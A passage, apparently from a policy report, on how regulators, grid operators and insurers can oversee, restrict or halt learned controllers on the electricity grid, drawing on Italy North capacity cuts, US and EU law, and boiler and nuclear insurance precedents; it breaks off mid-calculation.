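The Italy North figures may reflect TSOs using their knowledge of their grids to correct a poor calculation. There is good evidence that the calculation was unreliable. Coreso produced no day-ahead result in 15.70% of cases in 2025. IT faults on the centres' side accounted for 9.40 percentage points of this, and missing or invalid data from TSOs for 3.90. In the remaining 2.40% of cases, the software found no secure capacity or could not solve the model. ACER's review of 2024 also describes mismatches between the centres' optimised models and the TSOs' processes, and further errors introduced by the new export forecasts.

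The TSOs share the blame for this, because the centres depend on their data. All of Europe's centres are moving to a more detailed format for grid models, but ACER found that missing and poor-quality models from the TSOs were holding back the change. These faults help explain why the regional calculation has been slow to improve, but they cannot explain the cuts in Italy North, because Coreso and TSCNET did not use the new models in central Europe's regional operations in 2025.

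Even an unbiased calculation would lead to many cuts, because TSOs in Italy North use validation only to lower capacity. Suppose the calculation is equally likely to be 500 MW too high or 500 MW too low, and the TSOs always know the right figure. They would cut every result that was too high and leave the rest alone. The reduction rate would be 50%, and the market would get an average of 250 MW less than the grid could safely carry, although every cut was justified. The actual intraday rate of 55.16% is close to the 50% in this example. The day-ahead rate is well above 50%, so false reductions, the minimum values, a calculation that was usually too high, or excessive caution must account for the difference.

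The other reading is that TSOs cut too much because their neighbours bear part of the cost. A TSO takes the blame for a blackout, such as the one in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, while traders and consumers in several countries lose from a reduction in trade. Let p be the probability that an uncut capacity leads to an accident, L the loss from the accident, C the value of the lost trade, and s the share of C that falls on the TSO's own country. A TSO that cares only about its own country and would bear the whole accident loss makes a cut when

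p × L > s × C

For the region, the cut is worthwhile only when the expected accident loss, p × L, exceeds the trade loss, C. If an accident would cost €50 million, the lost trade is worth €100,000 and the TSO's country bears 20% of the trade loss, the TSO cuts when p exceeds 0.04%. The cut is worthwhile for the region only when p exceeds 0.2%. But a serious grid failure can also spread to neighbours, and a TSO that ignored their share of the accident loss might cut too little.

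To guard against excessive caution, EU law bars TSOs from limiting cross-border capacity to relieve congestion inside their own zones. The 70% minimum is meant to enforce this. ACER's *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management* (2025) estimates that meeting the minimum throughout Core in 2024 would have increased welfare by €580 million. In south-east Europe, it might have prevented 147 severe price spikes that summer.

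These figures show that withholding capacity is expensive, but not that the cuts in Italy North were unjustified. They come from other regions and measure the effect of missing the 70% minimum, not of validation. More trade can also require more redispatching and other measures against congestion, which cost the EU €4.3 billion in 2024.

The first reading has more direct support in Italy North, where the centres themselves report failed calculations and unrealistic minimum values. But nobody has published evidence that the cuts were the right size, and the TSOs had an incentive to cut too much.

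### ACER's enforcement proposals

ACER has urged the centres to issue coordinated actions and track what TSOs do with them. It has also concluded that the centres are hard to hold to account. In March 2026, ACER asked the European Commission to propose changes to the law (*Recommendation No 02/2026*).

At present, the national regulators concerned have four months to agree unanimously on whether a centre has broken the rules and what it must do to comply. They can refer the question to ACER, but only the regulator in the country where the centre has its seat (Belgium for Coreso, Germany for TSCNET) can impose a penalty. That regulator also bears the costs of proceedings that concern the whole region.

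ACER wants a faster procedure and the power to impose penalties if the regulator in the centre's home country asks it to. National regulators broadly supported the idea, though some were concerned about the shift in responsibilities. The need for unanimity can delay other decisions too. In early 2026, Core's regulators could not approve a package of ten changes to the day-ahead calculation because the Slovak regulator opposed one of them. They referred the package to ACER in March, and ACER made a decision in July.

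These proposals include no penalty for a TSO that makes an unnecessary cut. ACER sees no problem with enforcing a single TSO's obligations, which national regulators can do under national law. It finds enforcement much harder when all TSOs share an obligation and collectively fail to meet it, because the rules do not define each one's share of responsibility, and national penalties and procedures differ. ACER gives the common grid model as an example. Better enforcement might improve the calculation most in such cases, but ACER proposed no legal change for them and asked the Commission to study them further.

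### The data that would settle it

The regional centres already publish quarterly reports on capacity in Italy North, and TSCNET and Coreso's *Italy North Quarterly report for Article 16.3 of EU Regulation 2019/943* (2025) explains how to read them. To distinguish between the two interpretations, researchers would need a record of each cut showing the original calculation, the figure after any minimum value was applied, the figure each TSO requested, and the line that prompted the request. The size of the cuts matters as much as their number, but the headline rate counts a 10 MW cut the same as a 1,000 MW cut.

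Researchers could then rerun the calculation with the actual conditions. If the uncut capacity would have broken a security limit in 90 of 100 cases, the TSOs were mostly correcting errors. If it would have done so in only five, they may have been too cautious, although a 5% risk of a large blackout could still justify a cut. A fair test would also consider what the TSOs knew when they made the decision.

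If a TSO mostly reduced capacity when its internal lines were congested and redispatching was available but expensive, it would probably be passing its costs on to its neighbours.

The 2026 changes offer a simpler test. Coreso and TSCNET are removing the false reductions from their statistics, and in the second quarter they planned to introduce a new way of calculating the minimum value. If recorded cuts drop sharply afterwards, the TSOs' caution was not the main reason for the high rate in 2025.

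ACER's *Fourth amendment of the Day-Ahead Capacity Calculation Methodology* (2026) allows transmission system operators in the Core region to offer less than 20% of a line's maximum flow when security requires it. When they do, they will have to notify the market, justify the decision and submit an action plan.

### If a learned model did the calculation

The Italy North figures cannot be used to predict how often operators would overrule a learned controller. The centres' software uses a model of the physical grid to calculate limits on trade, not commands to equipment. TSO staff also have time to examine a day-ahead result, whereas the example controller changes its battery's output every few seconds.

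The figures are more useful as a warning about how to train and judge a learned model. A model trained to predict the capacity that TSOs finally approve would learn their corrections, but also their excess caution and the effects of the old minimum values. TSOs would then have little reason to change its results, and the reduction rate might fall from 80% to almost zero even if the model estimated what the grid can carry no more accurately.

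The same could happen with the example controller if the vendor retrained it on the utility's overrides. The utility might limit the battery to 100 MW on hot evenings because of a cooling fault, and the model might still apply that limit long after engineers had fixed the fault. Nobody would need to override it, so the log would not show a problem. The utility would have to test the battery at higher output under controlled conditions, with the reliability coordinator's agreement, to find the unused 100 MW.

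## What can public regulators forbid, require or punish?

No national rule in the United States requires a public regulator to approve a learned grid controller before a utility switches it on. Reliability coordinators approve remedial action schemes, but they are grid organisations, not government agencies. Public regulators have more influence over the company that owns the controller. They can set rules for the company, examine its records, fine it, or refuse to let it charge customers for the equipment. They seldom dictate how a particular plant runs, except in an emergency.

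### Six powers and who holds them

| Power | Who holds it in the US | When it takes effect | Can it stop a controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing standards | NERC and FERC for the high-voltage grid, state commissions for local networks | Before use, often by years | Only if a standard prohibits the controller |
| Approval before use | State commissions, for many new plants and lines | Before use | Yes, where the law requires approval |
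| Auditing | NERC's regional bodies, FERC, state commissions | Afterwards | No |
| Fining | NERC's regional bodies, FERC, many state commissions | Afterwards | No, though the owner may stop it to avoid further fines |
| Refusing cost recovery | State commissions for retail rates, FERC for transmission and wholesale rates | Usually after the company has spent the money | No, though the owner may never buy it |
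| Emergency orders | The Energy Department, and some state bodies | During the emergency | It can direct how a plant runs |

Approval before use is the only one of the six that gives a regulator a veto over a particular project. FERC can also veto standards, because a reliability standard does not bind US companies until FERC approves it. But FERC cannot write the standard itself. It can return NERC's draft or order NERC to address a subject, and then it has to wait for NERC to submit a standard.

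The Federal Power Act of 1935 put interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity under federal regulation and left each state to regulate its internal market (Slate, Parisot and colleagues, 2024, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by Electric Utilities*). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can also change practices that "directly affect" wholesale rates. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that these include programmes that pay customers to use less power. Slate and colleagues think a utility's use of AI could easily count as such a practice, even if the utility uses it only locally.

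FERC has already used its authority over prices to change an engineering calculation. Order 881, issued in December 2021, gave transmission companies three years to start adjusting their lines' power limits for air temperature, because a line can carry more power on a cold day. FERC justified the order partly by its duty to keep rates just and reasonable.

Both federal and state regulators could have authority over the example controller. If the battery sells into a wholesale market, its output affects wholesale prices, and FERC could regulate how the controller chooses that output. The state commission normally regulates voltage on the lines that serve homes and shops. Because one model controls both output and voltage, retraining it to satisfy one regulator might also change the behaviour that the other supervises.

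FERC can also make grid operators justify their rules. In June 2026 it voted unanimously to order all six regional grid operators to justify or rewrite their terms for large loads such as data centres (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Rewrite Large-Load Tariffs*). In October it approved Duke Energy's rules for such loads but rejected most of a plan from PJM (Utility Dive, 2026, *FERC OKs Duke large-load transmission rules*). A grid operator that wanted special market terms for learned controllers would likewise have to justify them to FERC, which could reject them.

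Fines work only if somebody discovers the breach. NERC's regional bodies can propose penalties for breaking a reliability standard, subject to FERC's review, up to a legal maximum of more than $1 million a day for each violation. Suppose an owner would save $200,000 by classifying a retrained emergency controller as a minor correction and skipping the coordinator's review. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the fine must exceed $4 million to make skipping the review unprofitable on average.

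### Paying for the controller

State commissions usually have more say over a new power plant than over the software that runs it. In September 2026, for example, North Carolina's regulators refused Duke Energy's request for a gas turbine because of its "staggering" cost and uncertain need, according to Utility Dive's *FERC rejects ComEd’s data center cancellation* (2026). Utilities rarely need a comparable permit to install a new version of a controller.

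It does need the commission's consent to charge customers for the cost. A commission that refuses has not prohibited anything, since the utility can still run the controller at its shareholders' expense. Few utilities would want to, because most of the savings from better control go to customers through lower rates. Let K be the cost of the controller, b the part of the savings that the shareholders keep, and r the probability that the commission allows recovery. The investment is worthwhile for the shareholders only if

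b > (1 − r) × K

If the controller costs the utility $6 million and shareholders keep $1 million of the savings, they can expect to profit only if the chance that the regulator lets the utility recover the cost is above 83%. A one-in-five chance of refusal would be enough to stop the purchase, even if the controller saved customers far more than it cost.

Utilities already have many other expenses. JPMorgan analysts project that US utilities will spend $1 trillion upgrading transmission and distribution over the next decade, E&E News reports, and public anger about electricity bills makes it harder to request more money. A commission that reviews costs may not review safety, so a cheap controller with a dangerous fault may get through a rate case more easily than a costly one with duplicate sensors and an independent check.

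### What New York can make its utilities do

New York's September 2026 inquiry is the clearest case so far of a state regulator asking about utilities' AI. For now, the Public Service Commission is asking the companies to describe their own AI, and its staff have not tested any models, although news reports called the inquiry an audit.

The commission's order requires "a complete inventory" of each company's uses of AI, along with its policies, procedures and protocols, according to Utility Dive. The commission will compare these documents with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The utilities must answer, and National Grid has said it will supply the inventory. The order does not require any of them to switch off a system or seek approval for a new one.

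The commission announced no findings against any company when it opened the inquiry. It listed general risks, including invented answers, biased results, wrong settings, cyberattacks and brittleness, and wrote that "the actual extent and scope" of AI in the utilities' operations "remains unclear". The uses it knew about were mostly advisory. For instance, the New York Power Authority analyses drone images to manage vegetation, and National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to find room on its network for large customers. The News International reports that a state official, Dennis DiBari, described AI in critical infrastructure as a kind of threat that did not exist a few years ago.

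The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. The example controller clearly fits this definition. A protection relay arguably does too, because opening a breaker can be considered a decision. Utilities may therefore interpret the definition differently and file inventories that are hard to compare.

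If the inventories reveal a problem, the commission can also write rules, set rates and penalise utilities that disobey its orders. It proposed cybersecurity regulations for utilities in June 2025, following a 2023 change in state law, according to *The New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps to Protect Critical Energy Infrastructure*, a client alert from the law firm Hodgson Russ. It could propose similar regulations for utilities' use of AI.

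New York's conventional audits have been slow. State law authorises the commission to audit the management and operations of large utilities every five years. It began an audit of two upstate companies, NYSEG and Rochester Gas and Electric, in 2016 and received the final report, with 81 recommendations, in early 2019. The companies finished carrying out the recommendations in March 2023, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Public Service Commission to audit NYSEG, Rochester Gas and Electric* (2023). Between the start of the audit and that date, the vendor of the example controller would have delivered at least 24 new versions. An audit on this schedule could improve how a utility manages its vendors, but any finding about a particular version of the model would be years out of date.

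### Montana's missing stop switch

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which took effect immediately after its enactment in April 2025, specifically addresses AI that controls critical infrastructure. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), if an AI system wholly or partly controls a critical facility, "the deployer shall develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and consider guidance such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

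The word "after" weakens the duty considerably, because the utility in the running example could switch on its controller before writing the policy. The section on infrastructure does not require the utility to have the policy approved, and the policy must consider NIST's guidance but does not have to follow it.

The original bill went much further, requiring the deployer to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The summary on LegiScan's tracking page, *MT SB212* (2025), still describes the law as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", which is no longer true.

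The rest of the act protects private computing from the state, which may restrict it only for a compelling interest. The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* limits such interests to aims "of the highest order" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. It lists making an AI-controlled facility develop a risk policy as one of them. That item does not cover a duty to install a stop switch, but the list is open-ended, and a regulator could argue that public safety justifies one. The act therefore places a modest duty on utilities and may make it harder for state agencies to add to it.

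Other states have considered copying the law. Ohio legislators introduced a version in summer 2025, and New Hampshire was considering a constitutional amendment later that year, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*. The institute campaigns for such laws and presents them as a way to attract investment.

### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

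Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department temporarily order a company to generate power or connect its equipment in wartime, or when the Energy Secretary finds that an emergency exists. The emergency may be a sudden rise in demand, or a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment. Neither FERC nor the states can exercise this power for the department.

PJM needed such an order in autumn 2026 to run Unit 4 of the Wagner power station in Maryland. It had used up the unit's permitted hours during the summer heat, so on October 23 it applied to run the unit again. The order took effect on November 18 and lasts until December 31, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Acts to Protect Mid-Atlantic Grid* (2026).

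A generator may refuse an operating instruction that would violate a regulatory requirement, and the limit on Wagner's hours was presumably one. The order removed that ground for refusal, because Section 202(c) protects a company from liability under environmental law when it breaks a rule to obey the department. A similar order might suspend a night-time noise limit on the example battery's cooling fans, but it could not make an empty battery discharge.

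Twenty-six days passed between PJM's application and the start of the order, which is far too long for an unexpected fault. The Department of Energy can move faster when an emergency is forecast. Its *Learn more about Emergency Response* lists two orders for the mid-Atlantic issued on June 30, 2026, and one for the Carolinas issued on July 2, all for hot weather.

The same list includes orders to keep coal plants open in Colorado and Indiana, a different and more disputed use of the power. The leading case concerns the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which its owner, Consumers Energy, had planned for years to close. The state's utility commission and MISO, the regional grid operator, had both approved the replacement plan. Despite these approvals, the Energy Department ordered the plant to stay open shortly before it was due to close in 2025.

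Michigan, two other states and several environmental groups challenged the order. On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* that the department had exceeded its authority. The judges relied partly on the sequence of the statute's provisions. Section 202(a) encourages utilities to plan together voluntarily, and 202(b) lets FERC compel connections at the request of a state or utility. Section 202(c) follows these two, and the court read it as close to a last resort. The court also gave weight to the fact that, for almost a century, states had decided which plants to build and close.

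The judges concluded that the Department of Energy (DOE) must identify a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply, and that the risk must call for immediate action "by DOE in particular, as opposed to by the states". The decision was unanimous (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The court wrote that the department's reading of the law "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). In December the court rejected the department's attempt to overturn the decision (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*).

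The Wagner order looks easier to defend than the Campbell one because the grid operator asked for it and it lasts about six weeks. An opponent could still object that the department cited "anticipated" demand rather than an immediate shortage. Judging by its number, 202-26-25, the order appears to have been the 25th of the year, which is a lot for an authority that the court called "rarely used".

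Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, see the coal plant orders as part of a shift in authority from FERC, the expert regulator, to the president. The Campbell ruling limits that shift but does not give the power to FERC. FERC must separately decide who pays. Consumers Energy joined the case to protect its right to recover from customers the cost of obeying the order, a question before FERC in other proceedings.

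### When the EU's AI Act applies

The EU regulates AI systems directly, whoever owns them. Its AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be used as a "safety component" in the management and operation of electricity supply. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) summarises safety components as those whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the infrastructure.

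The example controller might fit that description, since bad voltage settings can damage customers' appliances. But the Act's preamble defines safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure. A vendor could argue that choosing economical battery output is ordinary operation, not protection.

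| System | Is it likely to be high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Relay with settings written by an engineer | No, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out rules that people alone have defined |
| Learned model that cuts the battery's output to prevent an overload | Yes |
| The example controller's daily choice of voltage and battery output | Open to argument |
| Learned demand forecast that an operator reads before acting | Probably not, unless safety depends on it |

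Under this classification, a utility that puts all its emergency responses into fixed logic makes its controller safer but also gives the vendor a better argument that the learned part is not a safety component. The AI Act might then not cover bad commands that stay within the fixed limits.

If the controller is high-risk, its vendor must document it, manage its risks, test its accuracy and robustness, and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act does not prohibit fully automatic operation. Sharma and Pursiainen list the oversight measures the Act calls for where they are relevant, including limits that the system itself cannot override and supervisors with enough competence, training and authority. The Act also calls for a "stop" button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state. The example controller's 20 MW cap and fallback schedule are reasonable attempts to meet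 these requirements.

For high-risk uses in electricity, the Act has the vendor assess its own compliance and does not require an outside body to certify the system. A substantial modification needs a new assessment, but changes that the vendor planned for in the first assessment generally do not count as substantial unless they affect compliance. A vendor that described its quarterly retraining in advance could therefore keep retraining the system without a new assessment each time. Under NERC's rules, by contrast, a change to a remedial action scheme's logic would probably have to go back to the reliability coordinator.

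National authorities mostly act after a problem has arisen. They can demand documents, order corrections or take a system off the market. Breaches of the high-risk duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small firms). An order to withdraw a system is close to a veto over its continued use, but the authority must first know about the problem.

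These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 both the Parliament and the member states' governments backed a new date of December 2, 2027, for uses such as electricity supply. A system on the market by the starting date generally must meet the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, which gives vendors a reason to sell early.

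### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Security agencies have given more specific advice on industrial control than most legislators have. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. In this non-binding guidance, the agencies advise owners to understand the risks of AI, decide whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and failsafes in place.

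CISA has dropped six free cybersecurity assessments for operators of critical infrastructure, according to Utility Dive's *Santee Cooper turns to AI for forecasting* (2026), and the head of an industry coalition blamed severe budget cuts. Small utilities probably lose the most, since they are less able to pay for an assessment themselves.

In 2025, Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. It describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff competence, but is non-binding and adds no duties to those that companies already have under their licences and general law.

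Technical standards are also voluntary, but often more exact. Sharma and Pursiainen discuss two from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. TR 5469 covers the use of non-AI safety functions with AI-controlled equipment, such as the fixed logic in the example controller. TS 8200 covers people's ability to observe a system, take control of it in time and verify that they can do so.

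Voluntary frameworks can gain some force when a regulator uses them as a standard. New York intends to judge utilities' policies against accepted frameworks, and Montana requires deployers to consider NIST's framework. A New York utility that departs from an accepted framework may have to explain why to the commission that sets its rates.

### Energy regulators or AI regulators?

A regulator that knows the grid can judge what happens when a controller stops. Energy regulators also hold records of equipment, past failures and costs, and they already have powers that utilities take seriously. *The Hidden Regulators*, from NYU's CSMaP, describes public utility commissions as increasingly influential in AI regulation, which they entered partly because data centres need so much electricity.

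Regulators are weak at judging AI models. *Beyond Algorithms* (Castaneda and Jamison, 2025) argues that regulators' own use of AI will make them more effective only if they adapt their expertise. This applies at least as strongly when they inspect other people's systems. An engineer who can find a mistake in a relay's logic may not know whether a vendor tested its model on cases similar to the training data, which would make the model look better than it is.

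AI regulators are better placed to notice a fault in one vendor's model that recurs at many sites. Suppose a flaw causes an incident about once every 20 years at each site. A state commission with two such sites would wait ten years on average for the first incident, while an authority that received reports from 100 sites would wait about ten weeks. The authority could then start investigating, though it would need the energy regulator's help to judge how serious the incident was.

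However, a central authority does not need special knowledge of AI to collect those reports. NERC could collect them for the high-voltage grid if it had the power to demand them from vendors. The stronger reason for a separate AI regulator is that the same testing methods and some of the same mistakes appear in medicine, transport and energy, and few energy regulators could afford a team of specialists for the handful of controllers they oversee.

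Two regulators can issue conflicting orders. An AI authority in Europe might order a vendor to withdraw a seriously flawed model on a day when the grid operator is counting on 200 MW from the battery that uses it. If the utility has tested its fallback schedule at full output, it can comply and still supply the power. If it hasn't, someone has to choose between running a model with a known flaw and risking a shortage, and neither regulator sees both risks clearly.

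There are also systems that neither kind of regulator covers well. In the United States, the vendor of the example controller answers to its customer under a contract, but the vendor is not registered with NERC, and state commissions normally regulate utilities, not their suppliers. Regulators have even less control over home batteries. A company that controls 40,000 of them at 5 kW each can move as much power as the example battery, but each one is too small to concern NERC, and the local utility may not know which software version the batteries run.

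## What power do insurers have over a controller?

An insurer can influence parts of the example controller that most regulators cannot, for instance by refusing to cover the utility unless the vendor's model meets certain conditions. But the insurer cannot give the controller an order or switch it off, and the utility may be free to buy its policy from another insurer.

### Means of control

The bluntest option is to refuse cover. With an exclusion, the insurer still covers the battery against storms, for instance, but not against damage that a learned model causes. It can also attach conditions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of cyber insurers that demand multi-factor authentication before they will cover a company. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of several new insurers that specialise in AI.)

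Pricing leaves the owner more choice. The insurer can charge less for a well-run site, or raise the deductible (the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays). It has to inspect or monitor sites to find out which are well run. Trout cites a US study of car insurance in which drivers who agreed to monitoring tended to be safer already, and then became 30% safer.

After an accident, the insurer can dispute the claim if the policyholder broke the policy's terms. With a learned controller, the dispute may depend on records that few utilities keep. For example, if the policy limits a battery to 160 MW and nobody can show what output the model had chosen before the cells caught fire, neither side can easily prove its case.

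The example policy comes up for renewal once a year, while the vendor delivers four versions of the model a year. The insurer may assess one version and then cover three it has never seen, unless the policy requires the utility to report each update.

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because an owner who will not bear the full loss has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. In Trout's model, insurance improves safety only when the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard. In the pollution studies that Trout reviews, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes appears to have done harm overall, but insurance against rare and costly pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced it.

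### When a refusal becomes a veto

An insurer's refusal to provide cover stops an owner only if someone else requires that cover. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off most tankers carrying Iranian crude from marine liability insurance. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that nearly all major oil ports demand this insurance, so shipowners stopped taking the cargoes and Iran's exports fell sharply. Insurers have no legal authority over a tanker, but the ports do, and their requirement made the loss of insurance decisive.

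A lender, a regulator or a large customer can have the same effect on a battery's owner. Even then, the owner can get round a refusal if a rival insurer offers similar cover. Under the earlier voting rule, each willing rival adds another sufficient coalition. A large company may also be able to use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout expects that the biggest AI developers would do this if a law required insurance but allowed captives, and that the captives would do little to make the developers more careful.

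Suppose the bank that financed the example battery requires property insurance, and the only insurer willing to provide it excludes damage from learned control. The bank will not accept that exclusion while the model is running. The insurer can then keep the model switched off, but the utility can still run the battery in its fallback state.

### Boilers and building codes

Steam boilers are the older precedent. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has combined insurance with inspection since 1866. Many US states require regular boiler inspections and let an insurer's employee carry them out if that person holds a state commission. The state then issues the certificate that allows the owner to run the boiler. If an inspector reports a dangerous crack, the owner may therefore lose its legal permission to operate as well as its insurance.

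Insurers helped make boiler explosions much rarer over the following century, but better steel, welding and public safety codes also contributed.

Insurers' standards can also become law. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still drafts model codes for buildings. The codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. CSIS explains that insurers encourage adoption by grading each community on how strictly it enforces its codes and setting premiums accordingly.

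An inspector can measure the thickness of a boiler's wall and compare it with a number in a safety code. An inspector could check the example controller's fixed limits in the same way, but no comparable number exists for a learned model's behaviour within those limits.

### Nuclear power

Private companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants in the 1950s, partly because an accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits their liability and makes them share the cost of a large accident. Congress has since extended the act through 2065.

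The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the money adds up. Each site's owner must buy as much private liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. A surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million. The most that victims can receive without a further decision by Congress is therefore

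$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion

The owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so paying in full could take them more than six years.

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller of the first $500 million of cover. Its average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million a site, or 0.3% of that cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The pool's nuclear engineers regularly inspect the plants, and it uses their findings to set each plant's premium.

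The shared layer gives owners a financial reason to care about one another's plants. A company with ten reactors could owe almost $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Utilities also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they set up in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors score each plant from one to four and keep the results private. Ho Nieh, the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

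INPO membership is voluntary, but an owner would find it hard to leave. Since Three Mile Island, the commission has required owners to insure the cost of stabilising and cleaning up their own sites, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion a site. Only one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), sells this insurance. NEIL is a mutual, owned by its policyholders, and it requires its members to join INPO, as Trout notes in an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). An owner that left INPO could therefore lose the only policy on sale that meets the commission's rule. It would then have to convince the commission that it had equivalent protection of its own. The rule and the lack of a competing insurer give NEIL something close to a veto over a plant.

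The evidence on safety is encouraging, but the insurers' contribution is hard to isolate because the new insurance rule, NEIL and INPO all followed the same accident, at Three Mile Island. A year after the accident, US reactors ran about 60% of the time, whereas for the three years to 2010 the industry's capacity factor (its output as a share of the maximum possible) was above 90%, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). These figures measure performance, not safety, although a plant that rarely shuts down unexpectedly is probably in better condition. Camacho reports that 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work to fewer such shutdowns. Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023) also presents evidence that nuclear premiums are related to measures of safety.

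The insurance system has also never had to cover a worst-case accident. The pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, and no US accident has exceeded the first layer of cover. Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar US accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics of the act consider the limit an unjustified subsidy, while supporters argue that victims might otherwise wait longer for less money.

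Grid controllers would be harder to fit into such a system. Nuclear insurers cover about a hundred reactors in known locations under one federal regulator, but nobody has a full count of the learned controllers on the grid. Newcomers may also stay outside voluntary bodies. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

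### How insurers treat damage caused by AI

US insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 of them filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of large insurers' requests. CSIS takes the approval figure from an April report by The Information. Approved insurers can choose whether to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, has filed for one but says it has no current plans to apply it.

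Whether an exclusion applies to the example controller depends on the exact wording. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for US insurers, has offered an exclusion for generative AI since January 1, 2026. It is for general liability policies, which cover harm to other people and their property. The utility could argue that this exclusion does not apply because the example controller chooses voltages and battery output, not text or images. It could not argue this under the wording proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley, which excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a factory owner blamed the learned model for damaged machinery, Berkley could invoke the exclusion even if a faulty relay had caused the damage.

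For now, physical damage is one of the better-covered AI risks. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, published a table of 14 types of AI risk across eight lines of insurance, with about 80% of the combinations marked as excluded. Injuries and damage to tangible property from AI defects were still insurable under general and product liability policies, though CSIS cautions "at least for now". Whether damage to the utility's own battery is covered depends on its property policy, which has separate wording.

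Some of this cover may be unintentional. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not currently model or price AI risks. An insurer that does not know its client has installed a learned controller cannot set conditions for it, so the utility is covered without any supervision from the insurer.

A few insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly. In June 2026 CFC added AI cover to seven types of policy, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool it has evaluated itself. Beazley's underwriters ask clients how they govern their AI before covering them. CSIS puts the highest limits for such specialist products at $25 million to $50 million per client, which would cover only a small part of the cost of replacing a 200 MW battery. CSIS does not describe any of these products as a policy for grid control, but such policies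 may exist without being public because large utilities can negotiate their terms privately.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" covered by an insurance policy. Suppose the learned model charges the battery at a permitted rate, a cooling pump fails, and the fixed logic does not stop the charging in time. The insurer could blame the model, the pump or the fixed logic, and it has a reason to blame the model if the policy has an AI exclusion.

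### A tighter limit on the example battery

The figures in this example are invented. The insurer offers the utility a discount if the battery never discharges at more than 160 MW, instead of 200 MW. The utility would otherwise use the last 40 MW for 250 hours a year, which amounts to 10,000 MWh. Under the tighter limit it would sell that energy at less profitable times, so that

lost revenue = 10,000 × d

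where d is the average difference in price per MWh.

Suppose the tighter limit lowers the yearly chance of a major fire by half a percentage point. A fire would cost $300 million. The utility would pay the first $10 million and the insurer the next $100 million, while neighbours and customers would bear the other $190 million without compensation. The limit reduces the insurer's expected claims by $500,000 a year, and the insurer offers $450,000 of this as a discount. The utility also expects to save $50,000 on its own share of the damage. It accepts the offer if

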